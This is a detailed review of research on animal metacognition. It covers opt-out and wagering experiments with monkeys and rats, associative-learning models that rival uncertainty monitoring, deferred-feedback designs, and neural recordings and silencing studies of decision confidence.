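Beran and others had monkeys judge numbers of dots. Declining to answer earned no food, but each error brought a 20-second time-out, which gave the monkeys a reason to decline. A monkey that earns six pellets a minute misses two pellets during each time-out and gains one pellet with each right answer. If p is its chance of being right, answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than 2(1 − p), so the monkey should decline when p is below two-thirds.

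Crystal and Foote simulated this experiment, varying only the strength of the opt-out response, and found that food per minute peaked at a particular strength. A monkey could therefore learn how readily to opt out by how much food it gets overall, even though opting out earns nothing directly. The two monkeys had also earned food in earlier experiments for moving a joystick down, the same movement they used to opt out in this one.

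So removing the food reward for declining doesn't rule out learning from reward. Experimenters can go further by delaying feedback so the animal can't link it to particular trials, though Le Pelley has applied a learning model to that case too.

### Can an animal learn to avoid its own threshold?

Another objection to these models is that a stimulus near the animal's threshold is not a stable cue. A 3.62-second noise may seem short on one trial and long on the next, so it is hard to see how a rat could learn to avoid it. This is a good objection to the idea that the rat avoids particular noises, but both models attach rewards to impressions. The rat in the table takes the test on 53% of the trials with the 3.62-second noise, and it never has to recognise that noise. It only has to learn that it often goes without food when it answers after a noise that seemed to last about four seconds. This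 remains true as long as its hearing and the boundary between short and long stay the same.

The objection has more force when the boundary moves. In the experiment with numbers of dots, six dots was a hard trial when the central number was seven and an easy one when it was three. Crystal and Foote answer that training with each new central number changes the strengths of the "more" and "less" responses, while the strength of the opt-out stays constant. The monkeys got feedback after each answer, so they could have learned this way. If they did, they should have kept declining trials near the old central number for a while after each change, so the first trials after a change would be a better test than the session average.

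### Are the models psychologically empty?

Smith himself came to think that such models can't settle the question. He and his colleagues fitted two models to about 3,000 trials in which a macaque named Murph judged whether boxes of dots were sparse or dense. In the associative model, Murph's tendency to answer was weaker for impressions that had led to more errors in the past, and he opted out when that tendency fell below a fixed level. In the other model, he monitored his uncertainty and set two criteria. The associative model's predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, and the monitoring model's by 1.4.

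The monitoring model, when fitted to the associative model's predictions, differed from them by only 0.13 points on average. Smith and colleagues call the two models "psychologically empty" because they are mathematically almost interchangeable.

In the fitted associative model, the tendency to answer drops below the opt-out level when the error rate passes 22%, which is equivalent to answering only when p is above 0.78. (The fitted values work only if the model counts errors in percentages.) Murph's choices would be the same whether 0.78 stood for a response strength, an expected payoff or a level of confidence.

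The models are not equivalent in every case, though. The associative model always switches to declining at the same error rate on both sides of the boundary, while the two criteria in the monitoring model can move independently. An animal that declined mostly on one side would therefore be much harder for the associative model to fit. Smith and colleagues also compared the models on 17 simulated animals, but all had criteria centred on the boundary, so the comparison did not test this case.

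Smith and colleagues also point out that people produce the same curves as monkeys and say they decline because they feel unsure. A reward model would fit the human curves too, so a good fit doesn't show that monitoring is absent. This is a strong reply to Jozefowiez and colleagues' claim that Occam's razor "almost compels" the conclusion that animals lack metacognition, but it doesn't refute their more modest claim that the two standard tests can't establish metacognition.

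Jozefowiez and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the similarity between people and monkeys. They suggest that if a model without metacognition also fits people's behaviour, psychologists may need to reconsider how useful the concept is even for people. They note that people's feeling of knowing an answer depends on whether they can retrieve related cues, as simple associative learning would predict. They also object that "metacognition" names an ability without explaining how it works, and ask for a model of it that fits the data better than theirs. The monitoring model fitted to Murph's data isn't such a model, because its predictions are nearly the same as the associative model's.

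Smith and colleagues put more trust in experiments that affect some responses and not others. In one from 2013, macaques had to do a second task while they judged the dots. This disrupted opting out far more than it disrupted answering "sparse" or "dense". The associative models don't predict this, because they treat all three responses as strengths that compete on equal terms. A modeller could lower the strength of the opt-out whenever the monkey has a second task, but would need a reason to. The experiment suggests that opting out takes attention or working memory that answering "sparse" or "dense" doesn't. But working out the risk of a time-out could also take attention, so the monkeys may not have been representing their own uncertainty.

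Beran (2019), another of the 2008 model's authors, still saw important empirical and theoretical challenges to accepting that some animals are metacognitive.

### When is monitoring worth its cost?

An animal might also inherit a fixed tendency to take or decline risky tasks, without assessing its chances each time. Robin Watson's *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* simulates the conditions in which evolution would favour monitoring over such a tendency.

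Each simulated animal makes 100 choices between a guaranteed reward of 1 and a task that gives R for success and nothing for failure. The chance of success varies between choices. The animal inherits a bias towards taking or declining the task, and a level of metacognition, M, between 0 and 1. Its estimate of its chance of success scatters around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 − M. It adds its bias to the estimate, multiplies the result by R, and takes the task if the product is above 1. Metacognition reduces the animal's lifetime total reward by c × M, where c ranges from 5 to 20 (this c is unrelated to risk). Animals with higher totals leave more offspring.

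If the average chance of success is 0.5 and R is 2, an animal earns about 100 over its lifetime whether it always takes the task or always declines it. In the Watson simulations where the chances vary most, an animal with perfect estimates would earn about 132 before any deduction for monitoring, which is enough to offset even the largest deduction. Where the chances vary least, it would earn only about 109, which is enough to offset a deduction of 5 but not one of 10. The simulation results were consistent with this calculation, as metacognition evolved when chances varied a lot, while a fixed bias was usually enough when they varied little.

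Metacognition evolved most strongly when tasks were hard but the reward was large. With an average chance of success of 0.25 and a reward of 4, both fixed strategies again earn about 100, but perfect estimates would earn about 115 even when the chances vary least. A small improvement in the odds is worth more when the reward is larger. Watson's speculative example is an omnivore that can eat plants or use its energy to hunt prey that is more valuable but harder to catch.

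Unlike the simulated rats, these animals decline without disliking risk, because their chance of success can fall well below 0.5. In a two-answer test, a guess is right half the time, so an animal has less reason to decline than it might have in the wild. A species could therefore be good at judging its chances and still rarely decline in the laboratory.

Watson assumes that the opt-out task can be a valid measure of metacognition and sets aside the dispute about associative learning. The simulation could not settle that dispute because, as Watson points out, the results would probably be the same if the animals were estimating the size of the reward instead of their own chance of success.

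## Do animals still decline hard trials when feedback is delayed and shuffled?

If monkeys learn to avoid hard trials from trial-by-trial feedback, they should stop selectively declining those trials once the feedback no longer shows which answers were wrong. Experimenters can arrange this by holding back all food and time-outs until the end of a block of trials, then delivering them out of order.

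To see what delayed, shuffled feedback is meant to prevent, suppose a monkey judging boxes of dots has a separate tendency to answer "dense" for each density it perceives. After each "dense" answer, the strength of that tendency moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if the monkey gets food, or a tenth of the way towards 0 if it gets a time-out. The strength climbs close to 1 for boxes that look very dense, because the answer nearly always earns food, and hovers around 0.5 for boxes that look middling, because it earns food about half the time. If the opt-out symbol has a constant strength of 0.6, the monkey will answer when a box looks very dense and usually decline when it looks middling.

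Smith and colleagues suggest that immediate feedback might change the connections from visual to motor areas, perhaps with help from the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. This kind of learning is difficult when the outcome comes several trials later.

A block of four trials might go like this:

| Trial | Density level | Response | Outcome earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | "Sparse" | Food |
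| 2 | 33 | "Sparse" | Time-out |
| 3 | 30 | Opt-out | None |
| 4 | 52 | "Dense" | Food |

After each of the first three trials, the next box appears without any feedback. After the fourth, the monkey might get both pieces of food and then sit through the time-out, so the time-out now follows a correct answer to an easy box. The shuffling matters as well as the delay, because if the outcomes came in order, a monkey with a good memory could match the second outcome to the second answer. The monkey could still guess that trial 2 caused the time-out, but only if it already had some sense that trial 2 was harder than trials 1 and 4.

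The design doesn't remove all the information about which responses earn food, because blocks with more hard trials still bring less food. Suppose a monkey gets middling boxes right 50% of the time and other boxes 80% of the time, and gives each answer an equal share of the credit for its block. It would need about three times as many trials as with immediate feedback to learn how little food its answers to middling boxes earn. An animal that does thousands of trials could still learn this, though slowly. However, the monkey would have to remember four boxes and four responses until the end of each block, which would be hard to do by simple conditioning.

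### Declining by difficulty or by reward

In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) tested people and two monkeys with deferred feedback. The people and one monkey still declined trials adaptively, and their decisions to decline did not depend on the history of rewards within the task.

The monkeys' opt-outs did not simply match their error rates either. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, point out that the monkeys were as likely to decline stimuli they classified correctly 95% of the time as those they classified correctly only 24% of the time.

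A misplaced boundary could produce this pattern. Suppose a monkey divides sparse from dense at level 25 when the true boundary is 30.5, and its impressions of density vary with a standard deviation of 3 levels. Boxes at levels 22 and 28 are equally hard for it to classify. If it had to answer, it would correctly call the level 22 box sparse 84% of the time and wrongly call the level 28 box dense 84% of the time. If it had learned from rewards at each level, it would decline level 28 far more often than level 22, whereas if it declined when torn between the two answers, it would decline both equally often.

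This result counts against the idea that the monkey learned to avoid hard trials from their outcomes, but it also means that its opt-outs were a poor guide to its chance of being right. Jozefowiez and colleagues say that deferring feedback simply weakens the link between opting out and the chance of being right. They also think response competition could explain the result.

The second monkey's failure is hard to interpret. Jozefowiez and colleagues find it "pretty amazing" that even one monkey kept working without immediate rewards, and doubt that rats or pigeons would. An animal could therefore fail because it loses interest or can't cope with the delay, even if it can monitor its uncertainty.

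Deferring feedback also doesn't erase earlier learning, so a monkey that had learned from immediate feedback to avoid middling boxes could go on avoiding them. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010) addressed this by giving people and monkeys a series of qualitatively different tasks with deferred and rearranged feedback, so an animal's history with the stimuli in one task would be of little use in the next. Both species still declined the most difficult trials. Couchman and colleagues concluded that the monkeys might be using a higher-level process to monitor their decisions, which need not involve full self-awareness.

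### How a model can decline without feedback on hard trials

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, showed that a simple reinforcement learning model could still account for the key results from 2010. The model also accounted for several other findings that researchers had used against associative explanations. As Le Pelley describes the 2010 experiment, the monkeys received only deferred feedback on the most difficult trials. They could therefore have learned from immediate feedback on easier ones.

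Smith and colleagues describe models of this type as a row of registers, one for each way a stimulus can seem to the animal. Each register holds a strength for each response, and the outcomes of trials raise or lower those strengths. A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how such a model could decline hard trials before getting any feedback on them:

1. The simulated monkey gets immediate feedback on boxes at levels 1 to 20 and 41 to 60. The strength of "sparse" reaches 1 at all the low levels, and the strength of "dense" reaches 1 at all the high ones.
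2. What it learns spreads to boxes that look similar, losing about a tenth of its strength with each level. "Sparse" therefore has a strength of 0.61 at level 25 and 0.37 at level 30, where "dense" has a strength of 0.33.
3. The opt-out symbol has a strength of 0.6 at every level, because in the past it has led quickly to another trial and another chance of food.
4. The experimenter switches to deferred feedback and introduces levels 21 to 40. The simulated monkey answers at levels 21 to 25 and 36 to 40, and declines everything from 26 to 35.
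5. In a new task, it learns the new answers from easy trials, while the opt-out keeps its old strength. It then declines the hard trials there as well.

Deferring feedback makes no difference in this model, because all the learning happens before the hard trials appear. The model could also produce something like the 2006 pattern, because its opt-outs depend on how closely a box resembles the ones it has trained on, rather than on how often it gets that box right.

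It is hard to design an experiment that closes this loophole completely, because a monkey that never gets usable feedback can't learn what the "sparse" and "dense" symbols are for. Experimenters can tell people the rule, but a monkey has to learn it from reward.

### What Smith and colleagues answered

By 2014, Smith and colleagues were calling the associative explanations failures. Their later argument that associative and monitoring models are nearly equivalent applies to Le Pelley's model too. They also accused the modellers of a logical error in concluding that an animal is associative because it behaves as an associative model predicts. An animal that isn't associative might behave the same way.

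This objection is valid against the claim that monkeys actually learn this way, which the subtitle of Le Pelley's article suggests. But Couchman and colleagues, according to Le Pelley, had argued that their results ruled out low-level associative learning, and one working associative model is enough to refute that argument.

Smith and colleagues also question whether the associative account is simpler. As experimenters ruled out earlier explanations, critics proposed new ones, moving from avoidance of stimuli to reward history, response times and dithering. A single ability to monitor uncertainty would explain results from tasks on perception, memory, number, timing and foraging. This argument is strong against the idea that animals learn a different cue for every task, but weaker against a constant tendency to opt out, which is also a single mechanism that works across many tasks.

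In 2019, Smith and colleagues went further and argued that uncertainty at an animal's threshold can't act as a conditioned cue. They predicted that nobody would ever condition a reflex, such as salivation or blinking, to this feeling of uncertainty. If experimenters managed to do so, it would be evidence against their claim. Failed attempts would be less informative, since an animal might be able to use a state to choose between symbols even if that state couldn't trigger a reflex.

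Jozefowiez and colleagues think feedback is the wrong thing to argue about, because an animal needs some reason to opt out and, in their view, that reason can only be some kind of reinforcement. They compare this with research on whether animals can count. Animals in those studies also work for food, but researchers need to know whether they respond to the number of items or to something that varies with it, such as total area. Similarly, metacognition research needs to establish which information an animal uses when it declines. I think this is right, so deferred feedback can at best rule out one way of learning to decline, and other controls are needed to find out what the animal responds to.

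### Taking the opt-out to new tasks

Experimenters can also check for learned avoidance by changing the task. In a 2006 experiment by Washburn and others, four rhesus monkeys used an opt-out response in two other familiar tasks without further training. They used it less on trials where they could have known the answer.

In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) adaptively monitor uncertainty while multi-tasking* (2010), Smith, Redford and colleagues had monkeys work on several tasks together and found that the animals still declined trials adaptively. A general signal of uncertainty would explain this easily. Given time, a monkey might instead develop a separate avoidance strategy for each task, but it would have to keep switching strategies as the task changed.

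Transfer from perception to memory is the most demanding kind, because the two types of task are hard for quite different reasons. In the 2007 betting experiment by Kornell and others, monkeys that had learned to bet on their perceptual judgements also bet sensibly on their memory. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, trained monkeys on a perceptual task and then varied the cues available to them in a series of tests. The monkeys transferred their opt-out responses from perception to memory. Templer and others reported in 2017 that rats also transferred such responses between memory tests with different odours, though these tests all involved the same sense and the same kind of memory.

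Transfer makes it unlikely that animals rely only on cues specific to one set of stimuli, but they could still be using cues common to all hard trials, such as hesitation or the lack of a strong tendency to answer.

In *The psychological organization of "uncertainty" responses and "middle" responses*, Beran, Smith and colleagues tested whether declining is just a third answer for a third kind of stimulus. They gave six capuchin monkeys two tasks that used boxes with the same range of densities. In one, the monkeys could decline difficult boxes near the middle of the range. In the other, they earned food for classifying those same boxes as "middle". The capuchins learned the "middle" response but rarely declined.

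This could have an associative explanation, since only the "middle" response earned food. The experimenters therefore ran a second version that equated the overall pace and the rewards of the two tasks, and five of the six monkeys behaved as before. So an animal that can pick out the middle of a range won't necessarily decline trials there. But evidence about what capuchins don't do doesn't directly show what macaques are doing when they opt out.

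### Keeping something else in mind

Working memory holds information that an animal or person is currently using. In the 2013 experiment, the second task that disrupted macaques' opt-outs took up working memory. The two monkeys, Murph and Lou, judged the boxes first without the memory task and then with it. Each density level had 1.8% more lit dots than the one before, so the densest box had almost three times as many as the sparsest.

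Smith and colleagues report that the "sparse" and "dense" responses were unaffected, as they had expected. But the percentages of the three responses add up to 100, so the monkeys must have answered some boxes that they would otherwise have declined. "Unaffected" can therefore only mean that the monkeys could still tell sparse from dense, not that the frequency of these answers stayed the same.

People show a similar effect. In a 2008 study by Schwartz, a memory load sharply reduced how often people felt that a word was on the tip of their tongue. This fits the view that judging one's own memory uses working memory.

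The monkeys' results have at least two possible explanations, though. The load might have weakened their sense of being unsure, or it might have left them too busy to consider a third option that they used less often. The pattern of the remaining opt-outs would help to distinguish these explanations. If a monkey still declined only the hardest boxes, its sense of difficulty was probably intact, but if its few opt-outs were scattered across easy and hard boxes, the load had probably damaged that sense.

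### Six other explanations

The experiments in which Hampton's group found consistent evidence for metacognition were more systematic. In 2015, Basile and others gave rhesus monkeys a computerised memory test that they could either take immediately or put off until they had seen the answer again. A monkey that can tell when its memory is weak should ask to see the answer more often on those trials. The experimenters compared this explanation with six others:

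| Explanation | What the monkey would be doing |
| --- | --- |
| Behavioural cue association | Using its own hesitation or other behaviour as a cue |
| Rote response learning | Repeating a fixed response for each type of trial |
| Expectancy violation | Reacting to something surprising about the trial |
| Response competition | Looking only when no tendency to answer is strong enough to win |
| Generalised search strategy | Searching by a general habit, whatever it remembers |
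| Postural mediation | Keeping its body turned towards the answer, so that it needn't remember it |

Smith and colleagues report that none of the six found support. These results are probably better evidence of monitoring than the results with deferred feedback, because they bear on what the monkeys were responding to. Reward may still have helped teach the monkeys to respond to it. A monkey could learn from reward to look again when its memory is weak, just as it could learn to look again when a light comes on, but the weak memory would still be a private cue.

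### A confidence illusion

Even a monkey that judges its own memory or perception may do so indirectly. People expect to remember words better when they are printed in larger type, though type size doesn't affect how many they recall. They seem to treat how easily they can read a word as a sign of how well they will remember it.

Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon looked for a similar illusion in monkeys in 2017. The monkeys had to match pictures and bet on their accuracy either before or after each trial. The experimenters varied how easy the pictures were to see, which affected the monkeys' bets even when it didn't affect their accuracy. Ferrigno et al. (2019) later found evidence that monkeys' confidence depends partly on conspicuous features of what they see.

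The illusion is hard to explain if monkeys only learn how often each kind of picture leads to a reward in the experiment, since the clearer pictures didn't lead to rewards more often. But they may have learned over their lives that things are easier to judge when they can see them well, and applied this where it didn't hold. Their confidence would then rest on a public cue, one the experimenter can also see. The illusion makes monkeys' confidence look more like people's, but it also suggests that confidence in both species is partly inferred from cues rather than read directly from memory.

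### Newer tests

*Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, a 2024 study, varied the cost of looking for food and the food's value. The food's location was sometimes obvious and sometimes ambiguous. If looking were just a learned habit, cost and value should have no effect on it, or the same effect in both conditions. As in Call's test with apes, response competition would predict that monkeys that knew where the food was would look less when it was more valuable.

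Nine monkeys looked in a way that suggested metacognition. When looking took more effort, five of them looked less in the obvious condition but kept looking often when they needed to. The difference was statistically significant for only three of the five, possibly because there were too few trials. The value of the food affected three monkeys' behavior, which also challenged the associative account. These results show that some monkeys weigh the effort of getting information against their need for it. But individuals differed widely, so the study provides little evidence about how common this is among Japanese macaques.

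*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) tested whether monkeys use the speed of their answers as a cue. After answering, the monkeys waited for a possible reward, and longer waits indicated more confidence. Waiting time was normally unrelated to response time. The two became linked only when the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys' confidence still tracked their accuracy to some extent, which suggests that they could fall back on response times when a better source of information was impaired.

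## Does the brain hold confidence separately from the decision?

Disrupting a monkey's prefrontal cortex can make the monkey worse at judging its own answers without making the answers worse. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* lists several studies in which disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain, had this effect.

If silencing a brain region disrupts an animal's opt-outs, bets or waiting but not its accuracy, its confidence must depend on something that its decisions about the task don't need. The region might calculate confidence, or it might only relay it to the behaviour that uses it. Researchers use similar logic in activation steering, where they alter a language model's internal activity to see whether it abstains differently.

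Damage to confidence itself should make a monkey's opt-outs less selective, so that they no longer fall mainly on trials the monkey would get wrong. A monkey that is merely tired might opt out more often on every kind of trial but still sense which trials are hard.

### How long will a rat wait?

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, measured confidence by how long rats would wait for water. Ten rats sniffed mixtures of two odours and went to a left or right port depending on which odour was stronger. The mixtures ranged from an easy 80:20 to an impossible 50:50. Rats received a drop of water for a correct choice after a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds, but got neither water nor an error signal for a wrong one. They could give up at any time and start a new trial.

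The experimenters withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to see how long the rat would wait. Each of these trials and each error trial gave them both an answer and a measure of confidence. Each trial of an opt-out test gives only one or the other, because an animal that declines never shows what it would have answered.

Most of the rewards came early, so every second without water made it more likely that the rat had chosen wrongly. Lak and colleagues worked out when a rat that wants as much water as possible should leave:

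t = τ × ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ)]

C is the probability that the choice was right, and τ, which was 1.5 seconds, sets how quickly late rewards become rare. The rat earns an average of k drops per second over the session, which is what it gives up by staying. If it earns a drop every five seconds, k is 0.2, and it should wait about 1.9 seconds if it is 60% sure, 2.9 seconds if 75% sure and 4.6 seconds if 90% sure.

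The rats' choices were right about as often as guesses when followed by the shortest waits, and nearly always right when followed by the longest. This relationship also held among smell mixtures of the same difficulty, so the rats weren't just waiting longer after easy smells.

Lak and colleagues then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. They put thin tubes into nine rats and, on alternate testing days, injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. In the four rats whose tubes had reached the right place, accuracy stayed the same, and so did the average wait in all but one. But the rats now left sooner after correct choices and stayed longer after wrong ones, so waiting time was a poorer guide to accuracy in all four rats.

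The unchanged average waiting time rules out some simpler explanations. If the drug had made the rats impatient, or less interested in water, they should have left sooner after every choice. Two rats had misplaced tubes that also came close to the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and their accuracy fell. Three others had tubes too far to the side, and the drug affected neither their accuracy nor their waiting. These groups are very small, but they suggest that the effect depended on where the drug was delivered.

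A harder objection is that the rats had practised the odour task until it was routine. A well-practised skill may survive a disturbance that upsets a more flexible one, even if both rely on the same mechanism. It would help to find a region where a disturbance lowers accuracy but leaves the waits well matched to it. The two rats given the drug near their smell cortex can't provide that evidence, because the drug also reached their orbitofrontal cortex.

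Like the orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies near the midline of the brain, is involved in confidence. In *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, experimenters inhibited neurons there using a drug that acts only on neurons with an artificial receptor. With these neurons inhibited, the rats' waits became less sensitive to the strength of the visual evidence and followed their accuracy less closely.

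Factors other than confidence also affect how long an animal waits. In *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, stimulating the fibres that deliver serotonin to the orbitofrontal cortex made animals wait longer for a reward. A long wait on one trial is therefore weak evidence of confidence, so the evidence has to come from how waiting time varies with accuracy over many trials.

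### A pattern that looks like self-monitoring

In 2008, Kepecs and others recorded from neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex during an odour task. Many of the neurons fired in a pattern that matched models of confidence. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, calls this pattern the folded X. As the evidence gets stronger, confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors. The fall on errors is surprising at first, since one might expect an animal to feel surer about easy stimuli whatever it answers.

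Both halves follow from the simple model of noisy perception and a boundary. Suppose a rat's impression of a mixture scatters around the true percentage with a standard deviation of 15 points. It chooses a port according to whether the first odour seems to make up more or less than 50%. Its confidence depends only on how far the impression is from 50%. In the formula that Lak and colleagues use, an impression right on the boundary gives 50% confidence, and one that is 15 points away gives 84%. Working this through for their mixtures gives these averages:

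| Mixture | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50:50 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 56:44 | 66% | 79% | 72% |
| 60:40 | 75% | 81% | 70% |
| 80:20 | 98% | 93% | 64% |

The rat gets an 80:20 mixture wrong only when noise pushes its impression from 80% to below 50%. This is rare, and the impression usually ends up just below the boundary, at about 44% on average, so the rat has little confidence in its answer. Errors on a 56:44 mixture take much less noise, and the impression lands farther below the boundary, at about 40%.

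This model contains only an impression of a smell, a boundary and the distance between them. These are all first-order, so no part of the model evaluates the decision itself. Other models of the choice process also produce the pattern. *Choice difficulty and confidence in the brain* derives it from a network in which groups of neurons compete until one group wins, and notes that the rats in the 2008 experiment abandoned more of their wrong trials when the stimulus was easier.

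Kepecs and others argued that learned links between stimuli and outcomes could not readily explain the firing of the neurons they recorded. This is right if the rat links reward to the mixture itself, because it would then wait longer for easy mixtures whether its choice was correct or not. But in the behavioural economic model by Jozefowiez and colleagues, a simulated rat learns how much reward to expect from each response to each impression. Responses to impressions far from the boundary are rewarded more often, so these learned expectations would form a folded X too. The pattern is good evidence against avoidance of particular stimuli, but either monitoring or learning from impressions could produce it.

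Confidence does not always show the folded X pattern, either. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, reanalysed data from people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and reported their confidence with the same hand movement. Their confidence rose with the strength of the motion even when they were wrong. But Fleming describes an experiment in which the folded X became stronger when people saw more evidence after deciding. Late evidence gives people a chance to notice an error, so the pattern depends partly on when they get their evidence and when they report.

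### Silencing regions in monkeys

In 2013, Komura and others silenced the pulvinar, part of the thalamus deep in the brain, in monkeys that could opt out of a perceptual task. The monkeys opted out more often but classified the stimuli as accurately as before.

Lak and colleagues do not think this shows a loss of confidence. The monkeys may have opted out more because they became less willing to take risks or less attentive. They point out that opt-out tasks in general are open to this problem, since an animal that notices its attention or motivation has dropped could decline for that reason alone. The rats' result is stronger because silencing their orbitofrontal cortex changed which choices they waited for, while the average wait stayed about the same.

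Memory experiments have also separated confidence from accuracy. Fleming cites studies of people and work by Miyamoto and others from 2017 and 2018 in which disrupting or damaging parts of the prefrontal cortex changed confidence but not performance on the primary task.

The 2022 study *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* used the waiting measure from the rat experiments. After answering a perceptual or memory question, a monkey had to keep pressing its chosen picture for a time that varied between 5.25 and 11.25 seconds to get water. These were the monkeys that relied instead on their response times when the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. Confidence may therefore draw on more than one source.

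### One stream of evidence for both

Other experiments suggest that the choice and the confidence come from the same neurons. The best known is Kiani and Shadlen's 2009 experiment. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* describes its method. A monkey watched a patch of moving dots, only some of which drifted in the same direction. After a delay, it looked at a left or right target to report which way the dots had drifted. A correct answer earned a large drop of juice, and a wrong one led to a short time-out. On half the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, and looking at it always earned a smaller drop.

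The monkey did not know whether it would be offered this sure bet until after the dots had disappeared, so it had to assess the motion on every trial. The experimenters recorded from neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the parietal cortex. *Metacognition in human decision-making* explains that neurons there fire more as evidence builds up for one of the targets, and that their firing rises faster when the motion is stronger.

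An LIP neuron fired most when the monkey later chose the target that the neuron favoured, and least when the monkey chose the opposite target. Its firing was in between when the monkey took the sure bet, according to *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*. Fleming adds that the firing predicted whether the monkey would take the sure bet, even among trials with identical dots. This is very close to the two-criterion model, in which the animal declines whenever its impression falls in a middle region. A single quantity can determine both what the monkey chooses and whether it declines.

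Altering that quantity should therefore affect both the decision and the confidence. In a 2014 experiment, Fetsch and others used a weak electric current to excite motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. The monkeys' choices shifted as if the dots had moved differently, and their use of the sure bet shifted in much the same way. If confidence had come from a separate look at the dots, it should have kept following the actual motion on the screen.

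*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* instead used light to suppress neurons in one of these motion areas in two monkeys. This also biased both choices and confidence, but the effects soon faded. The monkeys otherwise used the sure bet sensibly, taking it most often when the motion was weak and brief. They were also more accurate when they turned it down than when it wasn't available.

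Artificial networks can learn to take a sure bet more often when the evidence is weak, without a separate part for confidence. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* trained a network on the dots task only to maximise its reward. The sure bet was worth 0.7 times the reward for a correct answer, so the best policy was to take it whenever the chance of being right was below 70%. The network in *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* also took the sure bet more often when the motion was weaker and briefer, as monkeys do.

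Choice and confidence also seem to develop at the same time. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch (2025), in *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*, trained monkeys to report both with a single eye movement. A model in which they build up together fitted the monkeys' behaviour well, but a model in which confidence starts to form only after the choice did not. Activity in LIP also reflected both, with almost no lag between them.

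### Two readouts from the same neurons

Choice and confidence can be different signals even when the same neurons carry both. In the usual account of LIP, evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a fixed level, and the monkey then chooses that option. At that moment, the average firing for the winning option should be the same on easy and hard trials, so it should not indicate whether the choice is right. Many models therefore base confidence on how far the evidence for the losing option lags behind.

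Zylberberg and Shadlen tested this by recording from 54 to 203 neurons at once in two monkeys. They used the neurons' activity in a tenth of a second just before the eye movement to predict whether the choice would be correct. Contrary to those models, neurons representing the winning option were more informative than those representing the losing one. Predictions from these neurons had an AUROC of 0.72.

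Average firing reached much the same level on easy and hard trials, but the average hid differences between neurons. Some fired more when the motion was strong and the choice fast, while others fired more the longer the monkey took. The choice was probably right when activity was high in the first group and low in the second, and these two activity levels carried nearly all the information about accuracy. The average across all the neurons, by contrast, was enough to predict which way the monkey would choose.

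The weighting of the neurons that best predicted the choice of left or right did so with an AUROC of 0.96, but it predicted whether the choice was correct with an AUROC of only 0.57. A later brain area could therefore get either signal from the same neurons by weighting them differently. Information about the choice appeared 165 milliseconds after the dots began to move, and information about accuracy appeared at 187 milliseconds, a difference within the margin of error.

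These monkeys had no way to report confidence and had not been trained to do so, so the signal wasn't a plan for an opt-out or a bet. For the same reason, the monkeys may never have used it. Zylberberg and Shadlen reply that their method was simple enough for another brain area to do the equivalent, and that the signal varied with motion strength and response time much as human confidence does. Those are good reasons to look for a use, but showing one would take an experiment in which altering the signal changes the animal's behaviour.

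Like LIP, prefrontal cortex can carry several signals at once. *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex* found distinguishable traces of stimulus strength, perceptual uncertainty, prior knowledge and the planned movement within a single prefrontal area in two macaques. Holding confidence "separately" can therefore mean holding it in a different pattern of activity within the same area.

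This also reconciles the evidence from LIP with the evidence from silencing regions. Lak and colleagues think the areas that make a perceptual decision probably also compute confidence in it, then relay that confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. Changing the neurons that supply the evidence would then alter both choice and confidence, while silencing the orbitofrontal cortex would disrupt the waiting but not the choice. On this view, confidence is read out separately from the decision but comes from the same source.

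Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, argue that a confidence signal fit for metacognition should also be abstract, meaning that it arises whatever the source of the information and guides more than one kind of behaviour. They found single neurons in rats that signalled confidence about both smells and sounds and predicted two different behaviours. Confidence may be less abstract in monkeys. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys' judgements of their own performance are more consistent within memory or within perception than between the two.

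### Being right or getting the reward?

Even an abstract signal might represent expected reward. Mainen and Kepecs (2009) describe the orbitofrontal cortex as a region that predicts outcomes, sometimes from past rewards and sometimes from confidence in a decision. In the odour task, a rat gets water only if it chose correctly, so a neuron that tracks how likely water is will behave just like one that tracks how likely the choice is to be correct.

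In *Metacognition in monkeys during an oculomotor task* (Middlebrooks and Sommer, 2011), two monkeys made a decision with their eyes and then placed a bet. Within a few weeks, they learned to base the bet on the decision. Neither what was on the screen nor their reaction times explained the bets, so the monkeys seem to have relied on an internal trace of the decision. Fleming also cites recordings from animals, including some by the same researchers, in which neurons distinguished right choices from wrong ones before any feedback. This is good evidence that the cue was private. But a monkey could use such a trace to predict how much reward a high bet would bring, without representing the trace as its own uncertainty.

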